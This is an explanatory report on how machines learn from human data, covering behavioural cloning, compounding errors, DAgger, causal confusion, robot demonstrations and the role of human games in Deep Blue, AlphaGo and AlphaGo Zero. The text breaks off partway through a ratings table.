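# Learning from human data: chess games, driving logs and text, and whether machines can surpass the people they learn from

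## What does it mean for a machine to learn from human data?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In many well-known cases, the examples come from people. Chess programs have learned from games that amateurs played online, self-driving cars from recordings of drivers, robots from movements that an operator steered, and language models (the programs behind chatbots) from text on the web. Each of these people is a contributor to the training data, however good or bad they are at the task. Research papers usually call contributors "experts", which can mislead. In the chess experiment in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), none of the "experts" was better than a weak amateur. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), the expert is software that puts jobs in a good order.

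### Four kinds of human data

Most human data began as a by-product of activities that weren't meant to teach machines, such as playing chess. Lichess, a free chess site, had published about 7.95 billion rated games of standard chess by June 2026. Each record lists the moves, the result, both players' ratings and, since April 2017, the time left on the clocks. Some of the accounts belong to chess programs, which are tagged in the files, so researchers who want only human play have to filter out those games.

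*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) released logs of 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller collection from the self-driving company Waymo, with 4,021 short segments of rare and awkward events, such as debris on the road or an animal in the lane. These segments come from both manual and autonomous driving, so a driving log may partly record a machine's driving.

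Web text is the largest of these by-products. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Of the roughly 6 trillion tokens used to train the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), 76.1% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The human share of this text is also getting harder to state. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the firm that prepared the model's training text generated over 8 trillion tokens by machine, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web material. People wrote the originals, so the rephrased text still contains their knowledge indirectly.

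Demonstrations are different because somebody performs the task in order to train the system. *PACER* (2026) concerns a robot that takes computer hardware apart. Operators steered it by remote control through 710 complete demonstrations: 130 each for the processor, the graphics card and the processor's fan, and 160 each for the memory and a connector block. The robot then made 350 attempts by itself. After each eligible failure or near miss, an operator took over from exactly that state and finished the job by remote control.

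Those takeovers are corrections, and they hold information that the demonstrations mostly lack. A competent operator seldom gets a memory stick half out and jammed, so the demonstrations contain few examples of what to do next. The robot gets into such states through its own errors, which can build up. In the method of *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees the motion the robot is about to make and can step in even earlier, before it happens. Training then pairs the rejected motion with its replacement and pushes the robot towards the replacement.

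Finally, people can judge an output without producing one. Waymo's collection includes such judgements alongside its logs. At chosen moments, expert raters scored each of three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. With chatbots, a person usually reads two answers and picks the better one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that judgements are much easier to give than demonstrations, and that the judge need not be close to perfect at the task. A person can often recognise a better performance than they could give.

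These kinds overlap. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a scheme that treats demonstrations, corrections and comparisons all as a person choosing one option from a set. The set has two members in a comparison, while in a demonstration it contains every way the person could have done the task.

Engineers often say that a system of this sort has a "human in the loop". In the strict sense, the phrase covers only corrections and judgements that people give during training, in response to what the system has just done. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly limit their own subject to feedback that is interactive and online, which excludes learning from demonstrations. By that standard, someone who played on Lichess in 2015 was not in the loop of a system trained on those games. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction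 in Machine Learning*, use the phrase more widely, for human involvement at any step, including the creation of the training data. This report uses the wider sense from here on.

### From a record to a policy

Before training on any of these records, engineers divide them into situations and actions. A situation (many papers write "state") is the information available to the system at a given moment, and an action is what it does next. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the action is the move, so a game in which each side makes 40 moves gives 80 examples. In Waymo's data, the situation consists of images from eight cameras, the car's path over the past four seconds, its speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The action is the car's path over the next five seconds.

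A policy is a rule that turns a situation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. It is now usually a neural network, a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. If $\theta$ stands for those numbers, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$.

The simplest way to get a policy from human records is behavioural cloning. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the policy gives high probability to whatever the person actually did. With $N$ recorded pairs of situation and action, the quantity to maximise is

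$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The logarithm is zero when the policy gives the recorded action a probability of one, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. A policy therefore scores very badly if it gives almost no probability to something that people do. *LM-GRASP* gives the same formula with a minus sign in front, as a loss to minimize.

Language models start the same way. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the objective as a sum of log-probabilities over all tokens in all texts and note that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) makes the same point.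 So a result about copying chess moves or steering may well apply to text, and vice versa.

### What a perfect imitator does

Take a chess position that turns up again and again in the records. In 60% of cases the player chose move A and in 40% move B. Let the policy give probability $q$ to A and the rest to B. Its average score in this position is

$$0.6 \log q + 0.4 \log (1-q),$$

and the maximum lies at $q = 0.6$. With natural logarithms the score there is about −0.67. A policy that put 90% on A would score about −0.98, because it would so often have given only 10% to the move that the player made. The perfect imitator plays A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

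This calculation does not depend on which move is better. Suppose that players win half of their games after A and 70% after B. As a group, they win 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% of games from this position. The perfect imitator also wins 58%, because it plays A, the worse move, 60% of the time, just as the group does. A player who always chose B would win 70%.

The example also shows why nobody should expect a program to guess every human move, since even the best single guess here is wrong 40% of the time. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that an amateur who faces the same position twice will not always play the same move. Maia-3, the strongest predictor of human moves reported in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), matches the human choice 57.1% of the time, and some of the moves it misses must be unpredictable.

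A trained policy doesn't have to choose actions in the proportions it learned. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output; near zero, the model almost always picks that output. In the example, a near-zero temperature would mean playing A every time, and the win rate would fall from 58% to 50%. If the two win rates were swapped, making A the stronger move, the same change would raise the overall win rate from 62% to 70%. Lowering the temperature helps when the most common human choice is a good one.

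### Learning from reward instead

Reinforcement learning starts from a different question. The system tries actions, a reward (a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one) comes back, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R],$$

where $R$ is the total reward from one run of the task and the average is over runs that the policy itself produces. In the chess position, a system that tried both moves often enough would settle on B, whatever share of people had played it.

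Behavioural cloning trains a system to match what people did in recorded situations. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the system for succeeding in situations that its own behaviour produces. Someone has to supply the reward, which is easy for chess and hard for considerate driving, and the system has to be able to fail many times without doing harm. When the reward is hard to specify, human judgements can help supply it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict what people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

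Board games avoid most of this trouble because the rules settle who won and a copy of the program can play the other side. Reinforcement learning in which a system acts against or among copies of itself is called self-play. The opposition gets stronger as the copies improve. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, trained its network through self-play and combined it with search, looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing an action. Search can strengthen a policy from any source, including one learned from people.

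Monroe and colleagues used one type of network both to imitate human players and to win games, which makes the contrast unusually clear. They trained it on human blitz games from Lichess to make Maia-3, which predicts what a player of a given strength will do, mistakes included. They also trained it on self-play games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's approach. The new network added over 100 rating points to Leela, and versions of the program then won tournaments against Stockfish, the usual favourite in computer chess. Leela also searches and Maia-3 does not, so the difference in training data cannot account for the whole gap in strength. But Maia-3 plays at human level because it was trained to predict human moves, not because of a limit in the type of network.

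### Better than whom?

Claims that a machine has "surpassed humans" often leave out which humans. Chess makes it easy to be exact, because it has ratings: a rating is a measure of playing strength computed from results, and on the common Elo scale a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 75%. Monroe and colleagues put weak players at roughly 500 and the strongest humans at about 3000, with the caution that the numbers shift between systems and groups of players. (Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, so its figures are not interchangeable with those of over-the-board tournaments.)

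Suppose that every game in a training set comes from players rated 1000 or below, as in the experiment with weak amateurs, and that their average rating is 800. A program that plays at 900 is better than the average contributor, and one that plays at 1100 is better than the best contributor. Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence only for the second case, in which a model earns more average reward than any of the people who produced its data. A program rated 1100 would still lose nearly every game to a grandmaster. It would need a rating above about 3000 to be better than the best human.

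The gap between surpassing the best contributor and surpassing the best human depends on the data. If world champions are among the contributors, the two are nearly the same. A program trained only on beginners' games, however, can beat every one of those beginners and still be a poor player. Text complicates the comparison further because the best contributor on tax law and the best on knot theory are different people. A model could know more subjects than any single writer without matching either expert in their own field.

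The first threshold, passing the average contributor, is fairly easy to explain. A program does not get tired or run short of time as a person does, and a policy that avoids a few careless mistakes will already do better than the average person who made them. Passing the best contributor is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues begin from the natural expectation that a model trained only to match human output can at best equal an expert. Their chess model received the moves and result of each game as text, without ratings, rewards or a statement of the rules, and its training score rose only as its predictions came closer to what people had played. Kaufmann and colleagues raise a similar doubt about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from demonstrations what reward the person was after. They say it struggles to outperform the demonstrator.

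In the worked example, the perfect imitator won 58% of its games, matching the group's average, while the group's best contributor won 70%. Closer imitation would not have won it any more games. If a system that began with human records ends up stronger than everyone in them, the extra skill must come from something other than imitation, perhaps from how it chooses among the actions it has learned, from search, or from a reward that isn't limited by the contributors' habits.

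## What goes wrong when a machine only copies human actions?

A perfect imitator does as well as the people it copies. Real policies make errors, and errors do more harm in driving than in sorting photographs. A program that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, but a policy that steers slightly too far left changes what its camera shows a moment later, perhaps to a view that no driver in the training data had. Researchers use the term distribution shift for this difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets when it acts. It explains how a policy can predict recorded human actions almost perfectly and still drive off the road.

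### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau described a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University after training on simulated pictures of roads. Making 1,200 pictures took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle curves did badly on sharp ones. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau replaced the simulation with a human driver. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel video image, passed it through only five hidden units and produced a steering direction. About five minutes of a person driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train it.

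Pomerleau saw that a good driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the recording has no examples of steering back there. The network needs those examples because it will sometimes stray. To supply them, he had software shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, showing the road as it would look from up to 1.75 metres off course. For each shifted image, the software also adjusted the recorded steering to allow for the displacement.

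Long straight stretches caused a different problem, because after enough of them the network would lose its ability to take bends. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 at a time: the ten that the network handled best, and five at random. The random replacements kept the store from filling with moments when the driver had steered wrongly. Networks trained this way drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, including on parts of the road that were not used in training.

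Shifting the images works because an engineer can calculate how the road would look from a metre to the left and how to steer back. Nvidia later used shifted and rotated views for its driving network. But nobody can easily calculate how a memory stick jammed halfway in would look or what the right response would be.

### How one slip becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average rate at which the policy picks a different action from the contributor, measured in the situations that the contributor gets into. If $J$ is the expected total cost (so lower is better), $\pi$ the policy and $\pi^*$ the contributor, then

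$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

The square comes from the worst-case assumption that after its first wrong action, the policy is in unfamiliar situations and incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. A slip at the first step therefore adds a cost of $T$, while a slip at the last step adds 1. The probabilities of a slip at each step sum to $\varepsilon T$. If all of that probability is on the first step, the expected extra cost is $\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$. If it is spread evenly over the steps, the expected extra cost is about half that.

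Suppose the policy agrees with the contributor 99.9% of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) on a task of 100 steps ($T = 100$). The bound is $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$ cost units out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow with $T^2$ on some tasks. Failure can happen without bad training in the ordinary sense. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, Ross and Bagnell's networks were not too small, since even a linear policy could work well, and they were not overfitted, since their error on held-out recordings was close to their training error.

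On most tasks, imitation does better than the worst-case bound suggests. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned about 3.3 hours of driving in a simulator, mostly or wholly by the simulator's autopilot. At 20 decisions per second, one minute of driving is 1,200 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the bound would be 1,440, more than the maximum possible loss of 1,200, so it guarantees nothing. Yet Kieto observed the policy driving for hours on an empty road without a collision, though not in a controlled test. Each recording had started with the car slightly off line, by up to 0.25 metres and 3 degrees, so the data contained some small recoveries. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, advises engineers to look for the causes of imitation failures in factors such as data coverage rather than blame supervised learning itself, and reports that learning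 from human demonstrations has also solved tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison failed.

### DAgger: asking the contributor again

When a policy gets into situations that the human contributor never encountered, one remedy is to run the policy and then ask the contributor what they would do in the situations it reached. Ross and colleagues called their version of this DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

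1. The contributor performs the task, and training fits a first policy to the record.
2. That policy performs the task, while software records the situations it gets into.
3. The contributor gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

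In the early rounds, the contributor can also make some of the decisions, because a poor first policy may otherwise keep ending up in situations that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human player supplying the correct steering. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Ordinary behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and had few examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

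In *Super Mario Bros.*, a player trained to copy a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations included no examples of getting free. DAgger collected examples of those situations, and the player learned to escape. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy per letter rose from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5% with DAgger. There, the program's previous guess is only a small part of the next input, so an error has less effect on the next guess.

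The corresponding bound on the extra cost is

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N,$$

plus a constant that does not grow with $T$, after enough rounds. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy over the situations collected in all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the contributor takes over immediately afterwards. When the contributor can put things right within a few steps, $u$ is a small number and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. With $u = 2$ and the earlier figures it comes to 0.2 instead of 10. (The comparison flatters DAgger a little, since $\varepsilon_N$ covers a wider range of situations and may well exceed 0.001.) But some errors are beyond repair. If a robot drops a glass, no later action helps, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the square returns.

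DAgger is still used. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method and applies a variant, HG-DAgger, in robot experiments. Its main drawback is that the contributor has to stay available. Researchers can't, for example, ask someone who played on Lichess in 2015 what they would have done in a position that a program reached by mistake.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

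*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* traced much of plain cloning's large apparent disadvantage against DAgger on long tasks, implied by the $T^2$ bound, to how the older analysis counted errors. The paper counts whole runs that contain at least one wrong action, rather than counting each wrong action. The policy and the contributor face the same situations until their first disagreement, so the share of runs with a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control, and distribution shift doesn't affect the calculation. If 10% of runs contain a disagreement, the policy loses at most 10% of the available reward.

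More demonstrations reduce that share, and for training with the log-probability score of behavioural cloning, the guaranteed rate need not depend on how long the demonstrations are. Take a contributor who always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's expected reward falls short of the contributor's by no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

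where $R$ is the largest total reward possible in one run, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies from which training chooses, and $n$ the number of demonstrations. $T$ does not appear. With $R = 1$, a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about $140/n$. So 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The bound can still depend on $T$ through the other quantities. If every step is worth up to one point, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If the policy also has a separate rule for each step, instead of one network for all steps, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ too, and the bound again grows with $T^2$. The bound also requires the set of candidate policies to include the contributor's own. When these conditions hold, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better in general.

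The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in an exercise on closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complicated policy. But every demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as the learner, so an exact copy was possible in principle. It may not be possible when the demonstrator is human. Later papers examine what happens when the copy cannot be exact or the demonstrator is imperfect.

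**Continuous actions.** A chess program can copy a recorded move exactly, but a program that copies steering will always get the angle slightly wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some systems, any smooth policy without randomness makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an offset that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. This can happen even in a stable system, one that settles down if left alone. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy.

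The proof relies on specially built systems, and the walking figure shows that continuous actions don't always make cloning fail. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning can work if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. More complex policies can help, including those that commit to several actions at a time, as most modern robot policies do. For some unstable systems, however, no method that has only recordings can avoid exponentially growing errors.

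People make occasional errors that they would not want copied. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model these errors as noise that replaces a good policy on a fraction $\eta$ of steps, and study what a learner needs to match the policy without the noise. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps $T$ in each one, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $T = 100$, only about one demonstration in 170 is free of errors, so the data may contain very few examples of the situations that arise late in an error-free run. If the learner can ask the same error-prone contributor what to do in the situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of $T$.

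The experiments used modular addition and school mathematics problems, with language models or artificial experts in place of people. Querying the teacher worked far better than copying when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it was not. The goal is a policy that matches the contributor without the slips, and such a policy would be better than the contributor.

An expert's policy can be too complicated for a machine to copy, even when the complications don't matter to the task. Someone who picks up a cup may use either of two equally good grips, for reasons that no camera records. Behavioural cloning tries to learn when the person uses each grip, although the choice doesn't affect success. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that can query the expert in situations the learner itself reaches needs only to be able to represent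 how much reward each action would lead to if the expert took over afterwards. Without those queries, that ability is not enough in general, whatever the method. In the paper's simulations, its method's advantage over both behavioural cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

Two of the people who wrote the 2024 analysis also worked on these replies, Dylan Foster on this last paper and Adam Block on the one about noise. The original theorem still holds, but the later results show how much depends on its assumptions, which human data will often violate.

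### Copying a correlate instead of a cause

A policy can also learn to react to the wrong thing. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this fault causal confusion in 2019. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well. A policy whose camera image includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it may never brake.

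The 2019 paper tested the idea on Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the picture. The extra information made the recorded actions easier to predict, but the resulting policies played worse. More data of the same sort does not fix this, because the light and the braking occur together in every recording. An intervention can separate them. If the policy drives towards a pedestrian with the light off and the contributor says "brake", the light no longer predicts the answer. The paper's solution was to train a network that could work with many different subsets of the inputs, then use a few expert queries or trial runs to choose among the subsets.

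Driving data encourages such shortcuts because driving changes so little from one moment to the next. In Kieto's training set, 89% of the short clips showed straight driving and only 2% showed any braking. A policy that never braked would be right about braking in 98% of the clips.

The actual cause of an action may not even be in the situation recorded with it. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot tasks. They could predict a person's action best from the observation ten steps earlier. People take time to react, but simple behavioural cloning pairs each action with the current observation. Policies that chose every action from a deliberately old observation did as well on these tasks as policies that planned several actions at once.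 Planning ahead may therefore help partly because it matches the human delay.

### Successful demonstrations that teach badly

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, found that whether a person completes a task is a poor guide to how well a robot will learn from the demonstration. They first used scripted demonstrations in simulation of grasping an object and inserting a peg, all of which succeeded. One set kept the path, the angle of contact and the timing consistent, and three others each varied one of these. For each condition, they trained four policies on 30 demonstrations each and gave every policy ten attempts.

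| Demonstrations | Success at grasping | Success at peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Varied path | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Varied contact angle | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Varied timing | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Variation in the demonstrations cut success by 70 percentage points on average. The team then tested whether people could learn to give consistent demonstrations. Ten novices practised with a headset that displayed a corridor for the hand's path, the right grasp and a speed limit, while ten others did the same amount of practice without these cues. Everyone then gave 30 new demonstrations per task without guidance, and the researchers trained a separate policy for a real robot arm on each person's demonstrations.

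Robots taught by the first group lifted a prism in 14% of attempts before the practice and 75% afterwards. The control group's robots went from 17% to 15%. With a cube that was not used in the guided practice, the first group's robots succeeded 91% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for the control group. On a longer task, placing two objects in a bowl in order, the rates were 55% and zero. Two months later, with no refresher, the first group's robots averaged 84.6% on new tasks with five kinds of fruit, compared with 45.6% for the control group.

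The effects are large for a study with ten people per group, but it used only one robot, one learning method and simple tabletop tasks. Sun and colleagues also fixed the number of demonstrations at 30, the smallest number that had reliably worked well in their set-up. With more demonstrations, a robot might cope with more variation among them. The researchers had checked that every human demonstration completed the task, and even the best-taught robots fell short of that.

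These results are probably compatible with ALVINN's need for more variety than its driver provided, because different things varied in the two cases. Pomerleau's shifted images added new situations, each with a predictable response. A person who approaches the same object at a different angle and speed each time shows the robot several responses to nearly the same situation, with only a few examples of each. Demonstrations can still be consistent when they include more than one solution. In another of the two-month tests, participants demonstrated both ways around an obstacle, 30 times each. The robots taught by the trained group went left in 42.5% of attempts and right in 57.5%, and succeeded about twice as often as the control group's robots.

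## What did human games contribute to chess and Go programs?

A chess program can check a move before playing it because the rules determine the next position, whereas a robot that copies a person usually detects a wrong action only after taking it. The program's builders can therefore use search to test moves suggested by human games, instead of relying on imitation alone. In 1997 human games mainly supplied advice about openings. By 2016 they were used in the first stage of training, and a year later the strongest Go program did not use them.

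### Deep Blue and the grandmasters' openings

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions per second and judged them with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up weighted features of a position, such as the remaining pieces and the king's safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) credits human grandmasters with the features that programs of this type use. Deep Blue's team also tried setting the weights automatically, so that a shallow search would match grandmasters' moves as often as possible. The large number of weights made this very hard, but the attempts helped guide the design.

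Recorded games had their most direct effect in the opening. Deep Blue had a small opening book, a few thousand positions with recommended moves that it played without calculating. It also had an "extended book", which software compiled from 700,000 grandmaster games. This covered several million positions from roughly the first 30 moves and gave each move that people had played a bonus or a penalty. A move scored higher if grandmasters had played it often, if strong players had chosen it, if it was recent, if it had led to good results and if commentators had praised it. The bonus could be worth up to half a pawn. Deep Blue then searched as usual, favoring moves with bonuses, but it could still reject them.

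Unlike behavioural cloning, the extended book took account of who had played a move and whether it had worked.

In the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won, human games guided its play only through move 19. The first nine moves came from the opening book. The extended book supplied the next eight, with bonuses so large that Deep Blue played them without searching. On moves 18 and 19 it did search, with bonuses of 17 and 9 hundredths of a pawn for two of the candidates. Then Kasparov played a new move, and the database was no help for the rest of the game. Deep Blue had a comfortable position by then, but it had to win from there by search and evaluation. The extended book gave extra weight to strong players such as Kasparov, so in winning the match Deep Blue beat its best contributor, who was also the best human player.

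### AlphaGo: imitation as the first stage

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that nobody managed to write good rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn the necessary knowledge, at first from databases of games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo did this.

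The first stage was behavioural cloning. The team took about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, which are high amateur ranks. They trained a 13-layer network to predict the move the person played. It was right on 57.0% of the positions kept back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

Playing by itself, without search, AlphaGo's cloned network had a rating of 1517 in the team's tournament. That is between a program ranked 2 dan on KGS, at 1298, and two ranked 6 dan, at about 1900. These comparisons are rough, but the clone was apparently weaker than the people it had copied. (Some models do beat all their human contributors by imitation alone; this one did not.)

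In the second stage, the team improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day and about 1.3 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the original network. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the 2-dan program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

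The team next trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Human games were poor training data for this. The database had many positions but only 160,000 game results, and successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but have the same winner. The network therefore memorised the games, and its error was 0.37 on new positions against 0.19 on those it had trained on. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained on one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on training positions.

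Finally, AlphaGo combined the networks in a method called Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position it runs many simulations, each of which follows a path through possible moves. At every step of the path it takes the move with the highest value of

$$q_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}.$$

Here $q_a$ is the average result of earlier simulations that went through move $a$, $n_a$ is the number of those simulations, $n$ is the total for all moves from that position, $p_a$ is the network's probability for the move and $c$ is a constant. The search first concentrates on moves that people often play. Each time it tries a move, that move's second term shrinks relative to those of other moves, so after many simulations the choice comes to depend on $q_a$. At the end of a path, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the outcome of a fast playout to the end of the game. When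 the search ended, it played the move that the most simulations had gone through.

For $p_a$, the team used the network from the first stage, trained only on human moves. It gave better results inside the search than the stronger network from the second stage. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. A search can reject bad suggestions, but it may never seriously examine a good move to which the network gives a very low probability. The value network, however, worked better when trained on games played by the stronger network.

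The human-trained network had a large effect on AlphaGo's strength. On one machine, AlphaGo had a rating of 2890, and replacing the network with a much simpler predictor lowered this to 2077. More accurate imitation did not always help, though. A version that predicted human moves with 57.0% accuracy beat AlphaGo's usual network, which had 55.4%, in 69% of games without search. But it took more than ten times as long to evaluate a position, and when both networks guided a search, it won only 5% of games.

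In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. By then the program was far stronger than the amateurs whose games were in its database.

### AlphaGo Zero: search as the teacher

The next step was to leave out the human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that even reliable expert data might limit the performance of systems trained to copy it. Their program AlphaGo Zero (2017) began by playing random moves. It was given the rules, a network suited to a square grid and the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original.

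AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs, a probability $p_a$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the result. For every move of a self-play game, the network guides a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi_a$. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move. Training then reduces

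$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the behavioural cloning score with a minus sign. AlphaGo Zero still learns by copying, but it copies its own search instead of a person.

For example, suppose the network gives 60% to move A, 30% to move B and 10% to everything else. The search follows A for a while, finds that it loses stones, and turns to B, whose positions look better. Of the 1,600 simulations, 400 go through A, 1,120 through B and 80 through other moves, so the training target is 25% for A, 70% for B and 5% for the rest. The search has corrected the network's preference for A without any outside teacher.

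The search can choose better moves than the network alone because it examines positions several moves later, where the consequences of a choice are easier to judge, and averages many estimates. Those estimates come from the same network, so the search can still be wrong, but training on the results of finished games corrects them over time. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which provides better training targets. If a network copied a fixed set of human games, its targets would stay the same however good it became.

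### The same network, taught by people

To compare self-play with human data, the team trained another network of the same 20-block design to predict the moves in KGS games. They used the same formula, with $\pi_a$ set to 1 for the move the person played. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0% after three days of training.

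The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger, although it never became as good at predicting professionals' moves. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a qualitatively different style of play from humans. They also wrote that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win professional games, but their table shows the opposite, with an error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-taught one.

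The comparison holds the architecture constant, but the training data differ in the number of games, the strength of the players and the information recorded for each position. Three days of self-play produced 4.9 million games, about 30 times as many as the KGS collection that the original AlphaGo used. The KGS players were amateurs, so the experiment did not test what an equally large supply of professional games could do. A human game record also gives only one move per position, while a search gives a probability for each possible move. These differences are part of the practical advantage of self-play, since a program can produce as many games as its computers allow, and the games improve as it learns.

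After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match between the two 100–0. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million self-play games and ran a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Human games in training? | Result against people | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,144 |
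| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
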